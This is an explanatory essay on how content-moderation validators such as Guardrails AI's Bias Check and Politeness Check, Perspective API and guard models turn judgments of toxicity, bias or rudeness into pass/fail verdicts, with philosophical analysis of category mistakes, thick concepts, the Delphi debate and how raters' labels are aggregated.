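# Value judgments as pass/fail validators: what goes wrong when software checks ethics the way it checks format

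## How ethical checks came to sit beside format checks

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a request. Many companies that build products on these models run the text through other software before a customer sees it. Much of that software consists of validators, small checks that each take a text and return a verdict of pass or fail.

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot whose answers feed another program. The answers have to be in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, and a validator can test whether each answer parses, meaning that a program can read it as JSON without an error. The bank also wants the answers to be polite, and it can install a validator for that too. The JSON test is a format check because someone has stated its criterion in full beforehand. The politeness test is an ethical check because its criterion, "polite", is a value word like "toxic"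 or "biased". Two people who agree on every character of a text may still disagree about whether it is rude, and a bare pass or fail can't record that disagreement.

### What a validator does

The company Guardrails AI publishes an open-source library of validators. According to its *Validators* page, each validator is a piece of code that encodes some criterion and tests a value against it. If a text meets the criterion, the validator returns a `PassResult` object, and the text usually goes on unchanged. If it doesn't, the validator returns a `FailResult`, and the software takes whatever action the developer has configured as `on_fail`.

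This sequence works the same way whatever the criterion is. In its tutorial *Create Custom Validators*, Guardrails AI uses `PassResult` and `FailResult` to build a test for lowercase text. In *Validator OnFail Actions*, it uses the same two objects to build a test for toxic language. The second validator is a toy example that fails any text containing either of two listed swear words. The company uses it to show how each of the seven ready-made actions would handle a model's output of "damn you!".

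| Action | What the software does after a fail | What comes out for "damn you!" |
|---|---|---|
| `reask` | Sends the model a message about the failure and requests a new text | A new reply |
| `fix` | Substitutes a corrected text that the validator supplies | "you!" |
| `filter` | Drops the failing field from structured data and keeps the rest | Nothing |
| `refrain` | Returns no output at all | Nothing |
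| `noop` | Records the failure in a log and does nothing else | "damn you!" |
| `exception` | Raises an error in the program | An error |
| `fix_reask` | Applies the fix, runs the check again, and reasks if the text still fails | "you!" |

A developer can also supply a function of their own in place of these.

Several validators, including Valid JSON, Uppercase and Politeness Check, use the action `noop` (programmers' shorthand for "no operation") by default. If a developer installs one of these and leaves the setting alone, the check logs failures but lets every text through. Guardrails AI's usage examples for the same three validators set the action to `exception`, so code copied from them will interrupt the program when a text fails.

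### The Guardrails Hub

Guardrails AI lists 65 validators in an online catalogue, *The Guardrails Hub*, where a developer can select any number of them and have the site generate the code. The list includes format checks such as Valid JSON, Uppercase, which passes a text only if every letter is a capital, and Two Words, which passes a text only if it has exactly two words. The same alphabetical list includes Bias Check, which is supposed to establish that a text is free from "biases related to age, gender, sex, ethnicity, religion, etc.", and Politeness Check, whose whole description is "Ensure generated output is polite."

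Each validator has its own page with a "Validator type" field. That field is "Format" for Bias Check and Politeness Check, as it is for Valid JSON and Uppercase.

Some of the catalogue's other labels suggest that the word "Format" may not mean much. Toxic Language, another ethical check, has the type "Moderation", so Guardrails AI has a separate word for this kind of test but applies it unevenly. The risk tags on the Hub also distinguish ethical checks from format checks: Uppercase is tagged "Formatting", Bias Check "Brand risk" and Politeness Check "Etiquette". There are signs of carelessness too. The one-line description of Responsiveness Check is also "Ensure generated output is polite", which looks like a copying slip. "Format" may just be a value that somebody left in a template. That explanation fits Bias Check less well, because the prose description on its page uses the phrase "bias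 check format validator".

The tag "Brand risk" is odd for a different reason. It groups Bias Check with Competitor Check, which flags mentions of rival firms, and Sky Validator, which fails any negative statement about a company named Sky Electric. A firm is entitled to decide what would embarrass it, and if Bias Check tested only for that, a rule the firm chose would be enough. But Bias Check's page recommends it "to ensure fairness of model output across various demographic groups", and a firm cannot determine what is fair to those groups from what would harm its brand.

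### The same design in other toolkits

NVIDIA has built Guardrails AI's validators into its open-source toolkit, NeMo Guardrails. NVIDIA's *GuardrailsAI Integration* lists ten that come already registered, with `toxic_language` alongside `valid_json`, `valid_length` and `one_line`. NVIDIA's sample configuration checks the model's output for toxicity, then checks that its length is between 10 and 500. The toolkit reduces each result to a true-or-false value named `valid`, which the developer's code can use to decide whether to block the text. MLflow, a toolkit for developing and evaluating machine-learning systems, also uses Guardrails AI's validators to grade model output.

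Both toolkits borrow from Guardrails AI, so they show that the interface is easy to reuse but are weaker evidence that other developers would have arrived at it independently. The any-guardrail library from Mozilla.ai is better evidence. Its documentation page *Types* defines one result format for every check, "so application code can swap guardrails without changes". The result always contains a `valid` field that is true or false, and it may also contain a score and an explanation. The library's catalogue, *Guardrails*, includes no tests for JSON or length, so the library resembles the Hub only in sharing a true-or-false field across its checks. Its detectors for off-topic text and hateful text both fill that field.

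According to the page *OpenAI Moderation*, OpenAI's moderation service returns a separate score for each of 13 kinds of harm, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for the service condenses the results into the `valid` field, which it sets to false if OpenAI has flagged the text or if the highest score exceeds an adjustable cutoff, 0.5 by default. The wrapper keeps the full set of scores, but a program that checks only `valid` never uses them.

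Giving ethical checks and format checks the same interface is useful because a developer can swap in a better toxicity check without rewriting the application, and can run five unrelated checks in a row with the same few lines of code. This convenience largely explains why the two kinds of check came to share an interface, and developers could have wanted it without believing that politeness is a matter of format.

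### Word lists, trained classifiers and guard models

Behind the common interface, developers build ethical checks in three main ways.

The simplest ethical check is a word list. The toy validator in Guardrails AI's documentation searches the text for either of two words. It fails "damn you!" but would pass "Damn you!", because the search is case-sensitive. It would also fail a remark about "damning evidence". The code performs a format check, since its criterion (the text contains one of these two strings) is complete and nobody can reasonably dispute the result. Only the validator's name, `BasicToxicLanguage`, and its error message, which includes the words "contains toxic language", make it an ethical check.

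A classifier is a model that assigns texts to categories. Developers train it on examples labelled by raters, people who read each text and record a category, or label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". When several raters read the same text, its label is often the majority's answer. The trained classifier gives any new text a score, usually from 0 to 1, and somebody has to pick a threshold, the cutoff at which a score becomes a fail. Protect AI's *Bias Detection Scanner* works this way, using a model trained to detect biased statements and a preset threshold.

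The most widely used toxicity classifier has been Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. It scores comments, and publishers first used the scores to assist human moderators. The New York Times, for instance, used them to decide which comments its staff should review first. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives that number as the peak, but Jigsaw has since put use at "almost two billion times a day" in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*. When generative models became popular, researchers and developers began to apply the service to model output, Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023), although Jigsaw had designed it for conversations between people. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used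 Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training text. Jigsaw will shut the service down after 31 December 2026, and in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* it offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement.

The third kind is the guard model, a language model that judges whether a text breaks a policy. Some guard models have a fixed list of forbidden categories. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take a policy that the developer has written. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for that model, described in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, instructs it to end its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE, so it gives a verdict without a score. In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, compared current guard models including Llama Guard 4, Granite Guardian 4.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5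 Content Safety. The firm's prompt for an earlier NVIDIA model lists 23 categories of unsafe content. Most are fairly specific, such as malware, threats and copyright, but the last is "Immoral/Unethical".

All three kinds are in use in 2026, though the evidence for how common each one is comes from research papers and product catalogues, not from counts of deployed systems. Guard models lead in new work. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes guardrails built on language models as "the dominant paradigm for safety classification", and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes external safety classifiers, including guard models, as "becoming a standard layer" in deployment. Both papers present their own guard models, so their descriptions are likely to be favourable. Word lists are still available too. The Hub has one called Ban List, and Pydantic, which makes tools for Python, supplies a ready-made function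 that refuses any text containing a blocked keyword.

These methods give different verdicts even when their names suggest they do the same job. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models with four simpler filters, one of them a word list. The filters flagged nothing in a set of 257,210 sentences, while the guard models flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, depending on the model. Part of this gap is due to scope, because the guard models also check for breaches of privacy and intellectual property, which the filters largely miss. Scope does not obviously explain why one guard model flagged nearly three times as many sentences as another.

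### One sentence through two checks

On its Bias Check page, the company gives "The movie was great." as an example of text that passes and "Why do men think that movie was great?" as one that fails.

The Valid JSON validator checks the second sentence's syntax, regardless of what the sentence is about. The sentence fails as it stands because no JSON value can begin with the letter W. It passes when written as `{"reply": "Why do men think that movie was great?"}`, but fails again if a comma is added before the closing brace. Guardrails AI uses the same kind of stray comma in its own example of a failing text, and the resulting error message gives the location as "line 1 column 28". Anyone can check that spot against the rules of JSON and confirm the result, and a person who gets a different result has made a mistake.

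Bias Check responds to what the sentence is about, or at least to patterns in its wording that a trained model associates with bias. In the sample code the threshold is 0.9 and the action is `exception`, so the question about men raises an error just as the stray comma did. The comma error could be traced to column 28, but this one can't be traced to a specific position in the text. One reader might object that the question treats all men as having the same taste. Another might see an ordinary question about audience ratings broken down by sex. Both could know the rules of English and still disagree about the question.

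Politeness Check has no threshold. It would instead use a language model to judge whether the sentence is polite. The default is OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. If the model returns an invalid response, the text fails unless the developer has chosen otherwise. A fail can therefore mean either that the model classified the text as rude or only that it did not return a valid response.

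Developers use the same terms for the errors of all these checks. A false positive is a text that the validator wrongly fails, and a false negative is one that it wrongly passes. Dataiku, a software company, warns that the small model in the bias check it sells has "a significant false positive rate" and offers a language model as a second opinion. The two terms assume a correct answer to compare the verdict with. The JSON specification provides one, but for bias or toxicity developers usually rely on the labels in a test dataset, as Artificial Analysis did when it scored its guard models. A false positive on the question about men would then mean that the validator failed a question that some group of raters had labeled acceptable.

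## What kind of mistake it is to validate a value judgment

Someone who objects when Bias Check fails the question about men might mean only that the question was harmless and should have passed. That is a complaint about accuracy, and a better model might fix it. Or they might mean that a program can't check for bias the way it checks for a stray comma, in which case passing the question would have been as misguided as failing it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) makes this second kind of objection to Delphi, a system that returned moral verdicts on situations people typed in. The paper calls the approach a "category error", a term that philosophers use fairly strictly.

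### Ryle's visitor to Oxford

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase "category mistake". In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagines a visitor to Oxford who tours the colleges and the library and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the institution that the colleges and library belong to. Ryle thought that philosophers who treat the mind as a thing alongside the body make the same mistake.

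The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* begins with simpler cases, such as "The number two is blue". Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition, but this sentence sounds odd to most people in a way that "2 + 2 = 5" does not. Its negation, "The number two isn't blue", sounds just as odd. The same test can be applied to ethical checks, where a fail amounts to "This text is toxic" and a pass to "This text isn't toxic". Neither sentence is odd, because texts are the sort of thing that can be toxic or rude, and people often describe emails and speeches that way.

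Ryle also held that category mistakes are meaningless. This was the orthodox view in the 1940s and 1950s, although W. V. Quine dismissed it as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If Ryle was right, a critic who calls a toxicity verdict a category mistake implies that the verdict has no meaning, and so can't also call it a false positive.

An ethical check can produce a category mistake in Ryle's sense, but only on strange input. If the bank ran its politeness check on an account balance, the validator would still return a pass or a fail, even though a number like 1,042.17 can't be polite or impolite.

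The Oxford story is closer to what critics have in mind. A developer who expected to find a text's rudeness at a particular line and column, like a comma, would be making much the same mistake as the visitor. How rude a text is depends on who wrote it, to whom and on what occasion, and the characters in the text don't always reveal these things. But a developer can build a politeness check without believing that rudeness has a position in the text.

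In a looser sense, a category mistake means treating something of one kind as if it were of another, and developers of ethical checks could do this in at least three ways. They could treat an ethical property as a formal one, like valid JSON syntax. They could mistake a prediction of what people would say about a text for a finding of what is right. Or they could assume that a question has a single correct answer because their software always gives the same one. A developer can make any one of these mistakes without making the others, so the term "category mistake" alone doesn't identify what went wrong.

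### Whether anyone can state the criterion for "rude"

Treating politeness as a matter of format assumes that someone could fully state the criterion for "polite" in advance. A long dispute in moral philosophy bears on whether that is possible.

The dispute is about thick concepts, a term from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate a thing while hardly describing it. Thick concepts such as "cruel", "selfish" and "rude" do both. A selfish act is bad in some way, but it must also involve putting oneself ahead of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that facts about the world guide people in applying a thick concept, and that when the concept applies, someone often has a reason to act. For example, an email is rude because of facts about it, and its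 rudeness is a reason not to send it.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that facts alone can settle a value judgment. She claimed that if a remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect, it is rude, and that it would be inconsistent to accept the description and deny the rudeness. This looks like a criterion for rudeness. A common reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, applies the same argument to "lewd", a word that many people reject. Someone can consistently agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and refuse to condemn it as lewd. If the description doesn't force a condemnation there, it presumably doesn't in the case of "rude" either. Foot's defenders can answer that a dried plum is still a prune, even if someone who admits that it is a dried plum refuses to call it one.

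Even if Foot was right, her criterion wouldn't turn a politeness check into a format check. Whether a remark causes offence depends on its readers as well as its text, and "lack of respect" is arguably another thick phrase that needs its own criterion.

In 1981, John McDowell argued more radically that a thick concept can't be separated into a neutral description and an added attitude. If it could, an outsider with no feel for the attitude could learn the description and pick out exactly the things that insiders call lewd. McDowell thought no outsider could do this, because nobody can anticipate how insiders will use the word without some grasp of what they see in using it. Other philosophers resist this conclusion. *From Thick to Thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) sets out two plans for reducing thick moral concepts to thin ones. Still others hold that the condemnation in "rude" is only part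 of how people commonly use the word, not part of its meaning. On their view, a validator could in principle detect the descriptive part, and the developer would add the condemnation by choosing what happens after a fail.

Trained classifiers seem to count somewhat against McDowell's view. A classifier doesn't understand the point of calling a text rude, yet it can often predict how raters will label texts it wasn't trained on. His defenders can reply that it was trained on a great many of the insiders' own labels and still makes errors, whereas McDowell's outsider would have to match the insiders exactly. Whichever side is right, a successful classifier doesn't give validators a criterion either. Training produces a very large set of numbers, and nobody can read a rule for rudeness off them the way one can read the rule about commas in the JSON specification.

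The three value words in this report's examples are thick to different degrees.

"Polite" has the most descriptive content, because much of politeness consists of conventions about greetings, titles and thanks that a person could write down. "Biased" has a purely descriptive use as well as a moral one. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased but not unjust. A bias check whose model responds to mentions of men and women may have picked up a descriptive pattern, while people who read its verdict take it as an accusation of unfairness. "Toxic" is nearly thin. It condemns a text as harmful but leaves open whether the harm lies in an insult, a threat, a swear word or a hostile tone, so developers have to supply most of the description themselves.

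W. B. Gallie proposed another reason why some value words never acquire a settled criterion. In his 1956 paper *Essentially Contested Concepts*, he argued that for certain concepts, such as democracy and art, endless dispute about their proper use is part of using them. A concept qualifies only if it credits something with a valued achievement. The achievement must be complex, so that people can rank its parts differently, and open to revision as circumstances change. Each side must know that others contest its use of the concept. To show that the parties are arguing about the same concept, Gallie also required that they all appeal to a shared exemplar and that their competition could plausibly help sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement.

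Fairness, the opposite of bias, meets most of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. People who want the same rule for every individual and people who want similar results for different groups both claim the word, and each side knows that the other does. "Toxic" fits the conditions badly because it names a fault rather than an achievement and its users share no exemplar. They may only be disagreeing about where a vague word stops applying. Politeness can vary without any dispute. People in one office may open every email with a greeting while people in another never do, and neither group needs to think the other misunderstands politeness. Whether a concept is essentially contested therefore has to be argued word by word. But a concept can lack a full criterion without meeting Gallie's conditions, and nobody has produced a full criterion for any of these three words.

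### Delphi and the difference between predicting and judging

An instructive dispute about treating predictions as moral findings concerns Delphi, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. When visitors to its website typed "helping a friend", it answered "It's good", and for "helping a friend spread fake news" it answered "It's bad". As Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, made by crowdworkers, who are paid online for small tasks. They drew the judgments from existing datasets and called the collection the Commonsense Norm Bank. Many of the situations came from the advice column Dear Abby and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One of the datasets excluded divisive topics, such as mercy killing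 and capital punishment, by design.

Delphi's answers agreed with the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time on examples it had not been trained on. Jiang and colleagues reported this as predicting "the correct judgment", and much of the dispute is about the word "correct".

Talat and colleagues illustrate their charge with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. The average guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that averaging works there because the ox has one weight that anyone can verify, whereas morality isn't that kind of empirical question. Majorities have also been wrong about morality. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold views about Roma that Talat and colleagues consider unethical, and a model trained on those people's judgments could inherit the views. They also argue that a system that issues moral judgments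 is normative, meaning that it lays down how things ought to be, whatever its builders intend.

In a later revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues defended Delphi as descriptive. They distinguished "people think abandoning babies is bad", which states a fact about opinion, from "abandoning babies is bad", which is a moral claim, and said that Delphi makes the first kind of statement. They took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that one might find patterns in many people's moral judgments and derive principles from them. This method also meant that the researchers didn't have to choose the principles themselves, which they thought scientists shouldn't do. They compared Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions by country since 1981 without anyone supposing that the social scientists who run it endorse those opinions.

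The survey comparison shows that predicting moral judgments need not be normative, but it works less well as a defence of Delphi. The World Values Survey reports what share of a country's respondents gave each answer. Delphi's output was "It's bad", with no indication of who thinks so. By Jiang and colleagues' own distinction, that output has the form of a moral claim.

Jiang and colleagues also combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as evidence of bias. It disagreed in 1.3% of cases, most often about people who were poor, homeless or of low social class. If Delphi only predicts opinion, these need not be errors, because the crowdworkers might have answered the same way. Calling them errors requires a standard of what is right, and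 Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated the system by prescriptive standards. That was surely the decent thing to do, but it means the project was never wholly descriptive.

The dispute is more evenly balanced over the comparison with guessing an ox's weight. Jiang and colleagues reply that if there are moral truths, averaging many judgments might approach them, just as averaging guesses can approach the number of marbles in a jar. Talat and colleagues assume that morality has no single verifiable answer, but a philosopher who believes in moral truths needn't accept that there is no single answer. Still, averaging only helps if the guessers' errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out, and a prejudice that most of them share won't cancel. There is also no way to check the crowdworkers' average as one could check the guesses about the ox by weighing it.

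Talat and colleagues also objected that a normative system can't be built from judgments that contradict one another. The reply is more convincing than the objection. Moral philosophers commonly start from conflicting intuitions and revise both their intuitions and their principles until they fit together, a method Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The starting judgments may conflict as long as the final principles don't. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve conflicts in quite this way.

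Both sides revised their positions. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) describe several category errors where the earlier version had one. The two they name are misunderstanding the difference between describing and prescribing, and treating morality as a test to be passed. The journal version of the Delphi work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), claims less than the preprint did. It presents the system as one that predicts "the moral judgements of US participants", who were mainly educated, white crowdworkers, and says that Delphi isn't ready to serve as an authoritative guide for anyone. The 92.8% is now the rate at which Delphi's predictions match the crowdworkers' labels. Stated that way, the result is hard to fault, but the article also argues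 that AI systems need explicit teaching from "moral textbooks", and Talat and colleagues had already remarked that "descriptive models do not require textbooks".

Delphi is an old system, but researchers still score moral competence by agreement with people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethics of language models and found that the evaluations mainly test whether a model can match human judgments on curated scenarios.

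Developers train a toxicity classifier on raters' labels, so its output supports a claim like "raters such as ours would probably label this text toxic". The message "contains toxic language" leaves out the raters, just as "It's bad" does.

### Deterministic procedures and determinate questions

A procedure is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input. A question is determinate if it has a single correct answer. The JSON validator is a deterministic procedure for a determinate question, so it is easy to overlook that a procedure can be deterministic when the question is not determinate.

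They don't. A program that failed every text with an odd number of letters, and reported the result as "rude", would be perfectly deterministic. In the other direction, mathematicians often test whether a large number is prime with a procedure that makes random choices and has a small chance of error, although every whole number above one either is prime or isn't. Consistency is a property of the procedure and tells nobody whether the question has one answer. (Some ethical checks lack even the consistency, since a language model may classify the same text differently on two occasions.)

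Delphi, for example, classed practising the drums as "okay" at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm. Even if it gave the same answers every time, nobody would conclude that drumming becomes rude between 12:15pm and 12:30pm. Jiang and colleagues list the case among the system's inconsistencies.

The 2025 article also describes a hybrid version that shows unusually clearly how many answers become one. The software collects Delphi's judgments on a whole event, its parts and paraphrases of it, along with the results of rules such as "do not kill". It records which judgments conflict, and a solver then looks for the judgment that best satisfies the logical constraints between them. Jiang and colleagues note that the record of conflicts can itself be the output "if a single judgement is not required", and that otherwise a deterministic optimisation reduces it to one. The software gives a single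 verdict because someone asked for one. It correctly returns a negative result for "mass genocide for greater good", but the reason to accept that answer is that genocide is wrong. The same procedure would also produce one answer about lying to spare a loved one's feelings, where the norms against lying and against hurting people do conflict.

### What a disagreement about bias shows

Suppose Ana and Ben both read the question "Why do men think that movie was great?" Ana calls it biased and Ben says it isn't, though they know the same facts. Philosophers give at least three accounts of this kind of disagreement, and which one we accept affects how serious it is to replace a judgment with a prediction.

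They don't affect the other two mistakes. Nobody in this debate thinks that bias is a matter of format, or that a question must have only one answer because a program always returns the same one.

A moral realist holds that some ethical claims are true whether or not anyone agrees with them. Ana thinks the question is biased and Ben thinks it isn't, so on this view one of them is mistaken. Their disagreement shows only that the matter is hard, or that one of them has missed something. A validator that tries to detect bias therefore makes sense to a realist. It may get the answer wrong, or its developers may trust it far more than they should, but neither is a category mistake. The realist can't accept, however, that predicting the raters' answer settles the matter, because all the raters might be wrong. Their agreement is at best evidence, and how good it is depends on how well they judge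 bias.

A relativist holds that such claims are true or false only relative to a standard. In the simplest version, "biased" is short for "biased by the standards of my community", so Ana and Ben can both be right. But they certainly seem to disagree, and this version implies that they don't, just as two people on the telephone don't disagree when one says it is raining in Leeds and the other says it is sunny in Lima.

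In his 2004 paper *Faultless Disagreement*, Max Kölbel defends the idea that two people can hold opposite beliefs without either having made a mistake. There is a short argument that this is impossible. If the question about men is biased, Ben believes something false, and if it isn't, Ana does. Believing something false is a mistake, so one of them has made one. Kölbel responds by making truth relative to perspectives. The same claim can be true in Ana's perspective and false in Ben's, and people are at fault only if they believe something that isn't true in their own. Many philosophers find this unacceptable in ethics, where it would also excuse a sincere racist whose perspective was coherent enough. It is more attractive for matters of taste and perhaps for some questions of manners.

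If relativism is true, replacing a judgment with a prediction is a smaller mistake, and on one version it is hardly a mistake. If "rude" means rude by the standards of a particular office, then accurately predicting what the people there would say on reflection comes close to finding out what is rude there, provided the raters share that office's standards. On Kölbel's version, a verdict is true or false only relative to a perspective, and a bare pass or fail doesn't specify one.

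An expressivist denies that the primary job of moral language is to state facts. On this view, which belongs to the family that philosophers call non-cognitivism, Ana expresses disapproval of the question and Ben declines to share it. They disagree as two friends do who want to eat at different restaurants: both can't have their way, although neither need have a false belief. (Many recent expressivists allow people to call moral claims "true", but they explain this as a further expression of the same attitudes.)

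On an expressivist view, validating a value judgment comes closest to being what Ryle called a category mistake. Calling a text toxic expresses one's own disapproval of it, while predicting that most raters would disapprove is a belief about the raters, which someone can hold accurately without disapproving of the text. Since a classifier presumably disapproves of nothing, its verdict can only report the raters' attitudes or serve to express those of the people who installed it.

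A critic of ethical checks therefore doesn't need to settle the debate about moral truth. Realists and expressivists both distinguish predicting people's moral judgments from making one, though for different reasons. Relativists do too, unless the raters' standards are the relevant ones.

### Courts, exams and food inspectors

Institutions give yes-or-no verdicts on evaluative matters every day. A court decides whether a driver took reasonable care, an examiner passes or fails an essay, and a food inspector decides whether a kitchen is clean enough to stay open. "Reasonable", "good" and "clean enough" are hardly less evaluative than "polite", and raters could surely disagree about them too. If nobody accuses the inspector of a category mistake, why accuse a developer who writes a politeness check of making one?

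The objection is right that reducing an evaluative question to two outcomes is not wrong in itself, since courts do it. But a court's verdict on reasonable care has a different standing from the output of a detector. When the inspector puts a thermometer in the refrigerator, accuracy is the only merit the reading can have. When the inspector closes the kitchen, that is a ruling. It changes what the owner may do, and it stands, even if it was a poor decision, until someone with the power to overturn it does so. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the decisions of judges and sports officials can be final without being infallible.

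A ruling can bind people who think it is wrong, so they usually want more from it than accuracy. They want to know who made it and by what right, and they want a way to challenge it. Talat and colleagues argue that systems like Delphi remove these things. The crowdworkers could answer for their own judgments, but they have no control over the new judgments a model produces from them, and no particular person holds those new judgments or is accountable for them. Some legal systems give citizens a right to challenge automated decisions, as the European Union does under its data protection law. But if a moral prediction is hidden inside a larger system, users have little room to contest it on principle.

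The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since courts also detect things. Whether the driver was doing sixty is a question of fact, and a court that convicts the wrong person has failed as a detector, even if it followed proper procedure. A ruling can also rely on a machine. Legislators make the evaluative decision when they set a speed limit, and they answer for it. A speed camera only measures, and a driver can dispute the fine before a magistrate. With a toxicity classifier, much of the evaluative decision lies in the labels and the threshold, and the developer who installs it may not know who made that decision.

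A firm has authority over what it sends to its own customers, so it can make its own ruling and use a validator to apply it, whether or not the rule is wise. The bank could tell its customers that it doesn't send replies that its politeness check rejects, name the department responsible for that policy, and let people complain to that department. It would not be claiming to have discovered rudeness in the text. If it used the same validator with the same settings but told the customer only that the reply "was impolite", it would be making that claim, and the customer would have no way of finding out whose judgment it was.

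## How people's judgments become a single label

If the bank's politeness check is a trained classifier, much of the judgment behind its verdicts came from raters the bank and its customers have never met. A developer wrote the question those raters answered, decided how many would rate each text, and chose a rule for combining their answers into one label. Changing any of these choices can change the label, even if every rater's opinion of the text stays the same.

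### Two definitions of "toxic"

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity for Perspective API differs from the one it gave its raters. The public definition covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion". *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), which Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman co-wrote, uses almost the same words as the public definition.

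*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes the raters' instructions, which described a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public definition requires both conditions, while the raters could apply either one alone. "Somewhat likely" is also a lower bar than the public definition's "likely".

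Suppose three raters read the comment "People who believe this should go back to school" under a news article. A finds it rude and expects it to drive people away. B finds it rude but expects people to stay and argue. C thinks it is a fair point but expects some readers to feel unwelcome and leave.

| Rater | Rude? | Likely to make people leave? | Toxic if both are required | Toxic if either is enough |
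|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes (2 of 3) | Yes (2 of 3) | No (1 of 3) | Yes (3 of 3) |

Under the public definition, only A finds the comment toxic, so the majority label is "not toxic". Under the raters' instructions, the vote is unanimously "toxic". Someone who knew only the public definition would take the "toxic" label to mean that the raters found the comment rude and expected it to drive people away, but only one of the three did.

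B's pair of answers is plausible. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so people evidently don't always leave when others are rude.

A developer could instead ask the raters about each condition separately and combine the majority answers. Two of the three say the comment is rude, and two say it is likely to make people leave. The comment therefore counts as toxic under the public definition, although most of the raters think it doesn't meet that definition.

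Legal scholars had already described this puzzle in courts with several judges. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it is not a quirk of majority voting. Their theorem is about groups that answer logically connected questions, such as "Is it rude?", "Is it likely to make people leave?" and "Is it both?" They showed that no procedure can meet all of these requirements:

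- It accepts any consistent set of answers from each person.
- It counts everyone equally.
- It settles every question by the same method, using only the answers to that question.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

In practice, a developer will probably stop requiring every question to be settled by the same method. The developer can have raters vote on the two conditions and derive the toxicity label from the results, or have them vote only on toxicity. With the public definition, the first method labels the comment toxic and the second doesn't. The reverse can happen when either condition is enough to make a comment toxic. If one rater says only that a comment is rude, another says only that it will make people leave, and a third says neither, each condition loses by two votes to one, so the first method labels the comment not toxic. The second method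 labels it toxic because two of the three raters find it toxic.

We can't tell from Perspective's labels how often any of this mattered, because Jigsaw didn't ask raters about the two conditions separately. According to Rieder and Skop, at least ten raters placed each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic", and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The raters also answered yes-or-no questions about threats, insults, profanity and the like. They didn't see the conversation a comment came from. This probably affected the result, since *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that raters judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they could see the context.

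An older study found that raters can agree that a comment is toxic without agreeing on why. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five ratings for each comment. Raters who found a comment toxic also chose categories for it, such as insult or threat. All five raters chose the same categories for just 0.4% of the comments that they all considered toxic.

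### The form of the question

Before that study, Kumar and colleagues ran a pilot to decide which word to use. They asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". About a tenth of those asked about "toxic" mentioned posts that were off-topic or not constructive, compared with hardly anyone for "offensive" and nobody for "hateful". A developer who uses the three words interchangeably is therefore asking raters somewhat different questions.

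Developers also choose how much room to leave for raters' opinions. *Discipline and Label* (2024) contrasts asking raters whether, in their opinion, a statement is hate speech with asking whether it contains features from a checklist, such as insulting language and a named social group. A checklist leaves less to personal judgment, but raters still have to decide what counts as insulting.

Even the layout of a form has some effect on the labels people give. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language using five versions of the same form. The version affected the share of tweets they labelled hateful or offensive, as well as the predictions of models trained on their labels.

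In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 of those ratings, covering 3,000 tweets. The share of tweets that people labelled hateful or offensive varied fairly little across the five forms, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. When language models did the labelling, the standard deviation was nearly twice as large, between five and six points. This matters because researchers increasingly use models in place of human raters.

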